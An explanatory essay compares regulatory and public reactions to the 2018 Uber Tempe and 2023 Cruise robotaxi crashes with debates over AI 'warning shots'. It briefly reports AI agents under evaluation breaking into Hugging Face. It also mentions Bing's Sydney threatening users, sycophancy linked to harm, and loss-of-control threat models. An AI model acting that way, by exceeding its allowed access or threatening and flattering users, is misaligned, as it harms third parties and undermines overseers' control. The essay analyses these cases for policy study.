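# Are responses to self-driving car crashes a good guide to how people will react to AI incidents?

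## What happened after the Tempe and San Francisco crashes

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and within weeks the state barred Uber from testing there. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks. Neither company's self-driving programme exists today.

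People cite both crashes as precedents in arguments about AI in general. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm in the real world or takes an action there that its operators did not allow. A warning shot is an AI incident, short of catastrophe, that could persuade people to act against a larger danger. If one death or one injury could halt companies as rich as Uber and GM, a fairly small AI incident might likewise be a warning shot that moves governments to control far more dangerous systems. Whether the crashes are a good guide depends partly on what officials did afterward and what they were reacting to.

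### Tempe, 18 March 2018

At 9:58 on a Sunday evening, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue, some way from the nearest crosswalk. The Uber test car coming towards her, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. Its safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

The fullest reconstruction of what came next is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates crashes but cannot make rules. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and a car at that speed can stop in well under half the distance that remained. But the software variously classed her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, never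 as a pedestrian, and it never predicted her path correctly. The car slowed slightly from 45 mph only because its route had a right turn ahead. With 1.2 seconds left, the system detected that a collision was imminent. By then, the braking that Uber's engineers allowed could no longer prevent the crash. They had ruled out emergency braking in that situation and relied on the human to act. Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking were off, as they always were when Uber's system was driving. Vasquez had spent about five seconds looking down towards a phone on which she was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

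The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also faulted Uber's self-driving unit for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about automation complacency (the tendency of people who oversee a mostly reliable machine to stop paying attention). It attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Before the crash, the state had no safety-focused process for approving tests, and it still had none twenty months later.

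Tempe police gave the public two contradictory accounts. The day after the crash, police chief Sylvia Moir told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the collision would have been hard to avoid for a human or a computer driver, and news coverage used the word "unavoidable". In June her department concluded that the crash had been "entirely avoidable" and that Vasquez was at fault. By then detectives had obtained the streaming records and found that Vasquez had looked down 166 times, for a total of almost seven of the last twenty-two minutes before the crash.

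Uber acted fastest, halting road tests almost at once in all four places where it ran them (the Phoenix area, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto). Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, who had courted the company by promising light regulation, suspended its testing on 26 March. Uber had already stopped its tests, so the order had little immediate effect, but it prevented the company from resuming them in Arizona. Uber let its Californian permit lapse at the end of March and shut its Arizona operation in May.

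Uber kept its self-driving programme despite all this. In December 2018, nine months after the crash, it returned to public roads in Pittsburgh, with two operators in each car, live monitoring of their attention and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. The following April, Toyota, its supplier Denso and the investment fund SoftBank put $1 billion into the unit. Uber gave it up only in December 2020, when it handed the business to a smaller developer, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. The unit was losing a lot of money, and the pandemic had badly hurt Uber's main business. Lyft, Uber's chief American rival, sold its own self-driving unit four months later, though its cars had killed no one. The crash delayed the programme and damaged Uber's reputation, but it is hard to show that it made Uber give the programme up.

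### Who answered for Herzberg's death

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because they had once run a campaign against drunk driving with Uber. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and left Maricopa County to decide whether to charge the operator, Vasquez. A Maricopa grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020, but no engineer or manager at Uber was charged. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

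The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the human nearest the controls can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little real control over, which protects the technology and its makers.

Before the Tempe crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two to one. The NTSB judged that this gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard. Uber also rarely checked the footage from the camera it had pointed at its operators. It relied on them to intervene at the last second, though their job was to spend hours watching a car drive itself adequately. The NTSB called the distraction of Vasquez, the operator in the crash, a typical effect of such work.

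But Vasquez had more control than the idea of a moral crumple zone assumes. She had a brake pedal, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or to hit her less hard. Her guilt also protected Uber only from prosecutors. The governor's order targeted the company, and most of the NTSB's findings concern its management. So the moral crumple zone describes what happened in the criminal courts fairly well, but the rest of the response less well.

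### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Nobody was sitting in the Cruise car who could have taken the blame in this way. Cruise was already in some difficulty before the crash. On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses driverless cars for paid rides, voted to let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge fares in San Francisco at any hour (CPUC, 2023). City officials had opposed this, and the fire department had logged dozens of cases that year of driverless cars getting in its crews' way. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars to operate on California's roads, asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated, and Cruise agreed to run at most 50 cars by day and 150 by night.

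The crash began at about 9:29 p.m., when a human driver in a Nissan struck a woman who had walked into a crosswalk against the signal, threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane, and drove off. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact, which it was programmed to respond to by pulling over out of traffic. It moved forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath, at up to roughly 7 mph. The software engineer Dan Luu, in detailed notes on the later investigation, writes that the car went no further because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg and the system mistook the difference in wheel speeds for a failed sensor. He notes that it could otherwise have travelled as much as 100 feet in search of a place to stop.

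Cruise's actions over the next day are known in unusual detail because the law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated them for the boards of Cruise and GM, and Cruise (2024) published the results. The first news reports had blamed the robotaxi for the whole crash and left out the Nissan, and executives spent the night trying to correct them. They had a 14-second clip that showed the Nissan's part but ended before the dragging. At 3:45 a.m., Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, worked out from the car's data that it had moved on with the woman beneath it, and posted this in a message channel with 77 colleagues present. A 45-second video showing the dragging reached staff at 6:28 a.m. Senior leaders discussed the dragging at a meeting soon afterwards and decided not to change their public statement. Press staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately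 after striking the pedestrian.

Cruise briefed regulators that same morning. In a preparatory meeting, one of its lawyers called the car's second movement the "biggest issue", and the team decided to play the full video and then answer whatever the officials asked. At 10:30 Wood began playing it for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety. His home internet connection kept freezing the picture, and two people present recalled that he paused after the impact to take questions and never resumed the video. The officials had not seen the dragging and did not ask about it, and nobody from Cruise brought it up. Much the same happened with the DMV an hour later. Around midday, a Cruise employee called the CPUC using talking points that left out the dragging. The written crash report to NHTSA also omitted it, because the paralegal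 who drafted the report had not heard about it. An update a week later left it out too.

In one meeting that day, at 3:30 p.m., the video played properly, and San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials noticed the second movement and asked about it. So Cruise's plan to show the video without explaining it could work if the video played. But by the afternoon Cruise's leaders had seen a full engineering analysis of the dragging, and they still did not call the DMV or NHTSA to make sure officials there had understood what happened. NHTSA received the full video that afternoon, but the DMV did not get it until 13 October, a week after *Forbes* had reported the dragging based on a local politician's account.

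On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's driverless permits. In its order to the company, California DMV (2023) said it did so because Cruise's cars might be unable to respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and because Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement, which the DMV had learned of from another agency. The public announcement, California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), cited four legal grounds, including misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety operator on board. The DMV was using its permit power, which is a regulator's legal power to let a company operate and to withdraw that permission at once. It needed no court or new law, and a hearing request from Cruise would not have paused the suspension.

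No one can be sure whether the DMV would have done the same if Cruise had been frank, because officials learned of the dragging and the omission together. The timing suggests that the omission mattered a good deal. On the morning of 3 October, the DMV's director already knew that a robotaxi had hit someone, and he still went to Cruise's offices for a meeting arranged to discuss expanding its fleet. According to Quinn Emanuel's witnesses, officials were angry on 16 October and told Cruise that it had misled them. Still, a car that drives on with a person trapped beneath it has a serious defect, and the DMV's safety ground might have been enough on its own.

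Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide within days and recalled all 950 of its automated driving systems to change the software. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. In December the company cut 24% of its staff, and eleven employees who had some part in briefing regulators left.

### What the omission cost

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found no proof that anyone had set out to deceive. The firm had read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, but it was working for the companies under scrutiny and interviewed none of the regulators. It also recorded second-hand accounts that a Cruise employee was relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging. Luu argues that conduct the investigators condemned is normal in technology companies, and that Cruise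 was probably more open than most of them would have been. If Luu is right, Cruise was judged by the standards of a safety-regulated industry for behaving like an ordinary software firm.

Federal prosecutors took a harsher view than Quinn Emanuel. In November 2024 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, that Cruise had accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors agreed to defer prosecution for three years if it met their conditions. NHTSA had already acted in September, with a *Consent Order* under which Cruise paid $1.5 million and amended four earlier crash reports. Chapman (2024), in *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order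 for crash*, gives Cruise's failure to fully report the pedestrian crash as the reason.

In California, Cruise first offered to pay the CPUC a $75,000 penalty. The judge handling the case asked why it should not pay $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days it had withheld the full facts. Cruise raised its offer, and Claims Journal (2024) confirms that the final penalty was $112,500. The CPUC's *CPED Monthly Activity Report* (2024) dates the decision to 20 June. According to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident* (2024), the commission also rejected calls for an independent investigation.

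| Authority | Date | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUC | June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information for 15 days |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1,500,000 | Incomplete crash reporting |
| U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California | November 2024 | $500,000 | False record in a federal investigation |

The three penalties total a little over $2.1 million, and all of them were for what Cruise told the authorities or failed to tell them, not for the injury. The pedestrian received $8 million in a private settlement, according to SFist. Both sums are tiny beside the more than $10 billion that GM had spent on Cruise since buying it in 2016, and the penalties were negligible as a deterrent. The damage to Cruise came from losing its permits and the trust of the people who could restore them.

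### Whether the crash ended Cruise

On 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis and move the company's engineers to driver-assistance features for ordinary cars. It cited the time and money needed to expand the service and growing competition in the robotaxi market. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, added that running a taxi fleet was not GM's core business. GM did not list the crash as a reason. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

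These reasons are somewhat credible. Ford and Volkswagen had closed their joint self-driving company, Argo AI, for similar reasons in October 2022, and no notorious crash had prompted that decision. A carmaker losing billions on robotaxis could decide to stop even without pressure from a regulator.

But the crash strengthened each of GM's reasons. Cruise had gone almost fourteen months without carrying a passenger in a driverless car, while still spending money and earning almost nothing. Waymo, meanwhile, kept its permits and built up a service of well over 100,000 paid rides a week. Much of the competition that GM cited had grown in Cruise's absence. Before October 2023, GM had been planning to expand Cruise to many more cities. Most likely, the crash and its mishandling made GM unwilling to keep funding an expensive, long-term project, perhaps years before it would otherwise have given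 up.

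## What people expect an AI accident to change

Two crashes badly damaged two companies. People disagree about whether an AI accident would do comparable harm to AI development as a whole, partly because they want different things from an accident. Some hope it would open the way to regulation, while others expect society to explain it away. Others value accidents mainly for what engineers learn from them, and some fear that the public will punish machines so harshly that it loses their benefits.

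### Accidents as an opening for regulation

The hopeful case is that an accident would let legislatures discuss measures that now look out of reach, such as a pause in AI development or mandatory outside oversight. Politicians usually find it hard to justify costly limits on a technology because of a harm that has not happened yet. After a visible failure, they can justify those limits as a response to something everyone saw. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that much stronger action may eventually be warranted, but that it will depend on stronger evidence of an imminent, concrete danger.

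*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a blood test to illustrate the psychology of a warning shot. Its author kept up a habit they knew was unhealthy, then changed their behavior almost immediately after a bad result on a routine test. The result added little to what the author knew but made the future feel real.

People who make this case mostly accept that the response could go wrong. A frightened government might restrict the wrong thing, or pay for more AI to defend against the AI that failed. So they want to draft policies in advance and agree which events should trigger them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* describes one such scheme, with five severity levels meant to show policymakers when to intervene as the risk of losing control of an AI system grows.

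The best evidence from cars is in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt that AI will be catastrophic. They compare Waymo, Cruise, Tesla and Uber, and find that the companies with better safety practices did better commercially. They think safety was part of the cause, and that the constant threat of losing a licence kept companies in check. *Tracking critical infrastructure AI incidents*, another forum post, contrasts Waymo's openness with Cruise's omission to argue that the leading AI companies should be transparent about harm.

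Four companies are a small sample, though, and two of them fit the pattern poorly. Uber's losses and the pandemic explain its exit at least as well as the crash does. Tesla, which Narayanan and Kapoor call aggressive, now runs robotaxis in Texas, as the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin notes in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026). Cruise is the only clear case of a company losing its permits and then its market.

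Missy Cummings, an engineer and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, wrote *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* for IEEE Spectrum in 2023, before the Cruise dragging. She argues that driving software and language models both work by statistical guessing, so both fail in ways that are hard to predict. In March 2023, for example, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected the laser readings that showed the real position. Cummings wants regulators to set operating limits for AI systems and issue permits accordingly, but she calls it irresponsible to demand a ban or even a pause.

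Her own experience is evidence against the idea that accidents produce rules. In 2016 she pleaded with a Senate committee to regulate AI in vehicles. Weeks later Joshua Brown died in a Tesla that was steering itself on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. Neither her plea nor his death moved the government to act, she writes, and by 2023 at least 25 deaths had been linked to AI in American cars.

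Not everyone accepts the comparison between self-driving cars and language models. Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* stresses that a system that arranges words differs fundamentally from one that drives on public roads, where lives depend on it. Cummings herself wrote that a language model may give you nonsense, while a self-driving car can kill you. The difference has narrowed because language models now run agents that act on other people's computers.

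### Why an accident might change nothing

In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024), the pseudonymous writer Gwern objects to the idea of a warning shot. Gwern argues that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw rather than a fact they observe. If an AI had done serious damage, people would call it a disaster. A warning shot is a failed attempt, and a failed attempt by a weak system tends to look clumsy or even funny.

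Gwern's main example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Sydney could not carry out its threats, so people made jokes and songs about it while Microsoft patched the behaviour. Gwern compares this with what safety researchers call the normalisation of deviance, in which something goes wrong without terrible consequences, and people infer that the danger was small and carry on. After a real disaster, investigators find many earlier events of this kind. Cold War nuclear near misses can likewise frighten people, or reassure them because no city was destroyed.

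Events in San Francisco partly support this argument. The California Public Utilities Commission voted to expand robotaxi service there even though the fire department had recorded robotaxis obstructing its crews. But the DMV got Cruise to halve its fleet weeks before a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development similarly think an accident can change minds only if people already know what it would mean, so the persuading has to come first. They base this on how news travels. Suppose an AI that manages intensive-care equipment kills patients in many hospitals. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update, and much of the public would have lost interest by the time investigators found the common cause.

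Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), argue that an AI disaster may not lead to restrictions. They make this case in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their main precedent is COVID-19. Some experts had long worried about leaks from laboratories that make viruses more dangerous, and after the pandemic nobody could rule out a leak as the cause, but the research continued largely unrestricted. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to draw the wrong lesson from an AI disaster. If a terrorist tricked an AI into helping to make a bioweapon, AI companies could say that the model had been too stupid to notice the trick and that they needed to build a smarter one.

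Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a small disaster could lead to a very large response. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. A minor AI disaster might lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, but only if people in government already wanted a ban.

By 2026 the term had spread well beyond campaigners. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's public account called the episode a "warning shot", according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, titled its next newsletter "The most urgent warning shot yet". A company and its critics can therefore both call an incident a warning while disagreeing about what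 they are being warned about.

### Accidents as lessons for engineers

Accidents can also teach engineers how to make a technology safer, which hardly depends on politics. Everyone already wants aircraft to be safe, and a crash gives investigators a real failure in full detail, which engineers can study, reproduce and design against. If AI is like this, pausing until it is safe makes little sense, because nobody can make it safe without experience of using it. It would be better to find problems while they are small and fix them as they arise. Bauranov (2026), in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, wants robotaxi companies to copy aviation, where the whole industry learns from each crash.

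Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this works for aircraft and rockets, but argue that AI developers are far from being able to do the same. In 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal. NASA's engineers understood every component, and they traced the fire to a probable cause, a wire with worn insulation near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, by contrast, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users. It was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases in which it had led to psychosis and suicide.

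By this standard, the two car crashes are closer to Apollo 1 than to sycophancy. The NTSB could list how Uber's software classified Herzberg, second by second, and explain why the car did not brake. Investigators could also establish that the Cruise car pulled over because it had misidentified the type of collision. But not everything self-driving cars do has been explained. Cummings describes "phantom braking", in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. NHTSA had counted 758 complaints about it in two Tesla models by May 2022, and the cause was still unknown when she wrote a year later.

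AI agents may also be easier to investigate than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Researchers from Redwood Research and METR, two organisations that study AI risk, reviewed about 1,300 long transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in. MINT Research reports that the researchers could describe how the agents coordinated, clashed and duplicated each other's work, though their major findings came only after OpenAI supplied fuller data. Engineers can use such transcripts much like a flight recorder, to learn what the agents did. They can learn much less about why training produced agents that would do it, and they probably need to know that to prevent a repeat.

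### The fear of punishing machines too harshly

Months before the Tempe crash, the behavioural scientists Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan warned in *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (2017) that the public would overreact to accidents. Joshua Brown's death was the only one of about 40,200 American road deaths in 2016 that every major news organisation had covered. They predicted an even larger reaction when a self-driving car first killed a pedestrian.

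They gave two psychological reasons. People judge a risk to be greater when they can easily recall examples, and heavy coverage makes examples easier to recall. People also show "algorithm aversion", losing faith in a machine faster than in a human who makes a comparable mistake. The result could be fewer customers, ruinous jury awards or "suffocating restrictions", each of which would delay cars that might save lives. They advised companies to admit in advance that accidents would happen. They also suggested that politicians could offer "fear placebos", inexpensive and visible gestures that calm people without giving up the benefits.

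Shariff and his colleagues took Brown's death as a sign of overreaction, while Cummings took it as proof that government would not react at all. Both can be right, because heavy news coverage doesn't always lead to regulation. The Tempe crash made news around the world, but by late 2019 Arizona was still not vetting self-driving tests for safety, let alone heavily restricting them.

Slotkin makes the same case with nine more years of evidence. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic signals across a third of San Francisco, and some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic while they waited for remote staff to confirm what to do. Videos spread widely and a city supervisor called for a hearing, though no car had crashed. On an average day, about 115 Americans die in crashes involving human drivers. Waymo's figures, which peer-reviewed analyses broadly support, show that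 its cars have 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers on the same roads. Slotkin suggests that we forgive human drivers because we can imagine them acting differently, and that when a machine is driving there is nobody to forgive.

He also gives examples of good and bad reactions to safety technology. Early airbags killed some people, mostly children and small adults, and regulators let carmakers reduce the force instead of removing the bags. But in 1974, regulators required cars that would not start until the people in front had buckled their seat belts, and drivers were so annoyed that Congress outlawed the device within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a larger example of a bad reaction, the backlash against nuclear power, which most people think severely limited its use.

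All of this assumes that the machine is safer than whatever it replaces. There is now good evidence of that for Waymo's cars, but nobody had such evidence for Uber's test cars in 2018. Slotkin points out that even today, federal rules require robotaxi companies to report crashes but not miles driven, so outsiders can't work out a crash rate for most of them. For AI systems in general, it isn't clear what unit of use should replace miles in such a rate.

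### Eight criteria for a warning shot

Advocates of a halt to superintelligence have proposed eight criteria for judging whether an event would work as a warning shot. They applied the criteria to pandemics, military AI and cyberattacks, and concluded that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response. They did not apply them to cars, so the ratings here are new and rough, based on the facts of the two crashes.

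| Criterion | What it requires | Tempe | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible | Met, since it happened | Met, since it happened |
| Timely | There is still time to prevent the larger danger | Met: Uber was only testing | Met: Cruise's fleet was small |
| Visceral | People notice it and feel it | Met | Met |
| Sudden | It creates a single shared moment | Met | Partly: the dragging emerged days later |
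| Unexpected | It upsets what people believed | Partly: specialists had predicted it | Partly: months of smaller problems came first |
| Attribution | People see AI as the cause | Mixed | Mixed |
| Backlash | People turn against further development | Against Uber | Against Cruise |
| Response availability | A workable policy is ready, with people in a position to push for it | Weak | Strong |

Both crashes do well on the criteria that concern shock, perhaps because anyone could imagine being the victim. After the Tempe crash, Stanford CIS (2018), a centre for internet law, observed that Brown's death had not shifted attitudes much, but few people use Autopilot, while almost everyone is a pedestrian.

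Blame is divided because the safety operator in Tempe and the hit-and-run driver in San Francisco were also at fault. The software alone caused the dragging, which is the part people remember, but much of the anger then turned towards Cruise's executives because of the company's silence. Luu quotes the law firm that investigated for Cruise and GM, which called the DMV's suspension a "self-inflicted wound" by certain senior leaders. A person who accepts that account could conclude that Cruise needed better managers without learning anything about AI.

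California and Arizona differed most in the responses available to them. California had a permit system, so the DMV could suspend Cruise under existing rules. California had already used its powers against Uber in 2016, when the company refused to comply with the state's law on automated vehicles. According to Stanford CIS, California revoked the registrations of Uber's cars, and Uber trucked them to Arizona, whose governor had mocked California for over-regulation. When one of Uber's cars killed Herzberg two years later, Arizona's governor could still order the company to stop, but the state had no process for deciding what Uber or anyone else would have to prove before testing on its roads.

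### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about whether people will blame an accident on AI in general or only on the company that caused it. Anyone who hopes an accident will lead to limits on AI needs people to blame the technology, which is what Shariff and Slotkin fear. Narayanan and Kapoor's account works only if people blame just the company at fault, because Waymo could not have gained from being safer if the public had held Cruise's crash against every robotaxi.

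Another disagreement is about who has the power to stop a system. The DMV had power over Cruise's permits, but that power ended at the state border, as Uber showed in 2016. Regulators also have to know that an incident has happened. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) use the Hugging Face break-in to argue that the United States needs better rules on sharing information about incidents.

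The deepest disagreement is about whether there will be time to correct mistakes. A car crash has limited consequences, and even a bad policy on self-driving cars can be reversed later, though many people may die and a great deal of money may be lost in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that mistakes with superintelligence could not be corrected. In their view, an AI able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any warning would have to come from a much weaker system, and people could dismiss the warning for that reason.

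Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations don't give consequential decisions to a system until it has proved reliable in less important work. If a robot sent out for paperclips stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it ran anything important. This is a good description of how companies adopt most technology. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in an internal evaluation, so they did damage before a cautious customer could have rejected them.

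Some people who expected AI to develop fairly gradually have become less confident that it will. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, had long held that view and thought that people would make AI safe. In September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). By contrast, suspending Cruise's permits still worked even though the DMV took 22 days after the crash to learn what the car had done and suspend them.

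## Whether the reaction spread beyond Uber and Cruise

Arizona's order of March 2018 stopped only Uber, and California's suspension of October 2023 stopped only Cruise. Waymo kept operating in both states. An accident restrains a whole technology only if blame or distrust spreads from one product or company to others of its kind, which is called spillover. These crashes probably caused some spillover in public opinion, but they had very little effect on federal rules and hardly any on the business of Waymo, the main rival.

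### Rules for the whole industry

The NTSB wanted the Tempe crash to lead to changes beyond Uber. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, told a Senate committee that Uber had made improvements but that the agency was still worried about the safety culture of the many other companies running similar tests (*Highly Automated Vehicles*, 2019). At the time, 21 states had no rules on such testing.

In letters sent the next month, the NTSB (2019) asked NHTSA above all to require a safety self-assessment from any company testing on public roads. NHTSA already encouraged companies to publish these reports, which explain how a developer handles twelve aspects of safety, such as object detection and the car's behavior after a crash. The NTSB also wanted NHTSA to evaluate the reports and check that each company had adequate safeguards, including monitoring of its safety operators. It asked Arizona to make developers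 apply for permission to test and to have experts judge each application, which would have to include a plan for dealing with crashes and inattentive operators.

NHTSA (2020) turned down the main request on 6 March. It knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such reports, and it thought voluntary disclosure was the "best and quickest way" to achieve transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider once there was more agreement. The lack of consensus is a fair objection to grading the reports, and Sumwalt had himself acknowledged that a "vision test" for a self-driving car would be hard to devise. It is a weaker objection to collecting them, since a company can describe its safeguards before anyone has agreed on how to judge them. When NHTSA asked for comments on a possible safety framework, the NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) cited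 Tempe again and attached a list of recommendations that still needed action.

The main federal change came in June 2021, when NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or driver assistance, the most serious within a day. The order went to 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). NHTSA's acting head, Steven Cliff, said the data would help the agency find safety problems quickly and help "instill public confidence", according to Land Line's *NHTSA mandates crash reports from automated vehicle companies*. His statement did not mention Tempe. Herzberg's death was probably at most one of several reasons for the order, since the order came more than three years after she died and five months after a change of president, and it also covered systems like Tesla's Autopilot.

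NHTSA later used the order to penalise Cruise, and has since loosened the requirements. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days to report a death, an injury that needs hospital treatment or a collision with a pedestrian, and no longer requires them to report some minor collisions. NHTSA justifies the order on the grounds that the technology is evolving rapidly and being tested on public roads, and does not cite the Uber or Cruise crash.

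NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that its staff often took several days to follow up on a report anyway, and that most companies contact the agency at once about noteworthy crashes. Neither early contact nor the one-day deadline helped in Cruise's case, because the company left the dragging out of both its briefing and its written report.

NHTSA's closest step to what the NTSB had wanted was a January 2025 proposal, *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025). Independent assessors would have examined a company's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Participation would have been voluntary. NHTSA wrote that the data, methods and metrics needed for minimum safety standards did not yet exist, much as it had told the NTSB five years before. It has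 since withdrawn the proposal. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), NHTSA had finalised one rule on automated vehicle technology by March 2026. It was also trying to remove old rules. Transport Topics (2026) reports that the agency proposed to stop requiring brake pedals in driverless vehicles.

California went further with Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024. From July 2026, police can send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. Companies must also give emergency crews a way to reach them and keep their cars out of an area when told to. The emergency provisions address complaints that San Francisco's fire department was already making before the dragging. In 2025 the DMV drafted broader rules that would require more reporting and allow penalties short of full suspension. Cruise's overall record may well have encouraged these changes, but they are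 hard to attribute to the crash itself.

### What happened to the rivals

Several other companies stopped testing after Herzberg's death. Toyota paused its tests on public roads because it thought the crash might affect its test drivers emotionally. The chipmaker Nvidia also suspended its road tests, and nuTonomy, a start-up, stopped in Boston at the city's request. These pauses were temporary, and Waymo did not pause at all. Nine days after the crash, it announced plans to buy up to 20,000 Jaguars for its fleet. In 2020 it opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, where the crash happened.

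Waymo grew even faster after Cruise's suspension. By November 2026 it was running in 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*) and giving more than half a million rides a week (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Most of this expansion came after the dragging, which suggests that neither regulators nor passengers held Cruise's conduct against its main competitor for long.

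Waymo also had a good safety record to show them. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (0.67 per million miles against 3.77). The human figure is adjusted upward for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) gives a reduction of 81% in injury crashes. For all crashes serious enough that people would normally report them to the police, the reduction was 68% overall but only 35% in San Francisco.

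We can learn little from these results about freeways, where Waymo has had the most trouble lately, because its human benchmarks exclude freeway driving. In May 2026 the company paused freeway rides because its cars might enter closed construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis over the fault, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). It had recalled thousands of cars in May for a different software fault. Freeway rides resumed later in the year, but on 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and a video of an officer swerving in front of it spread widely.

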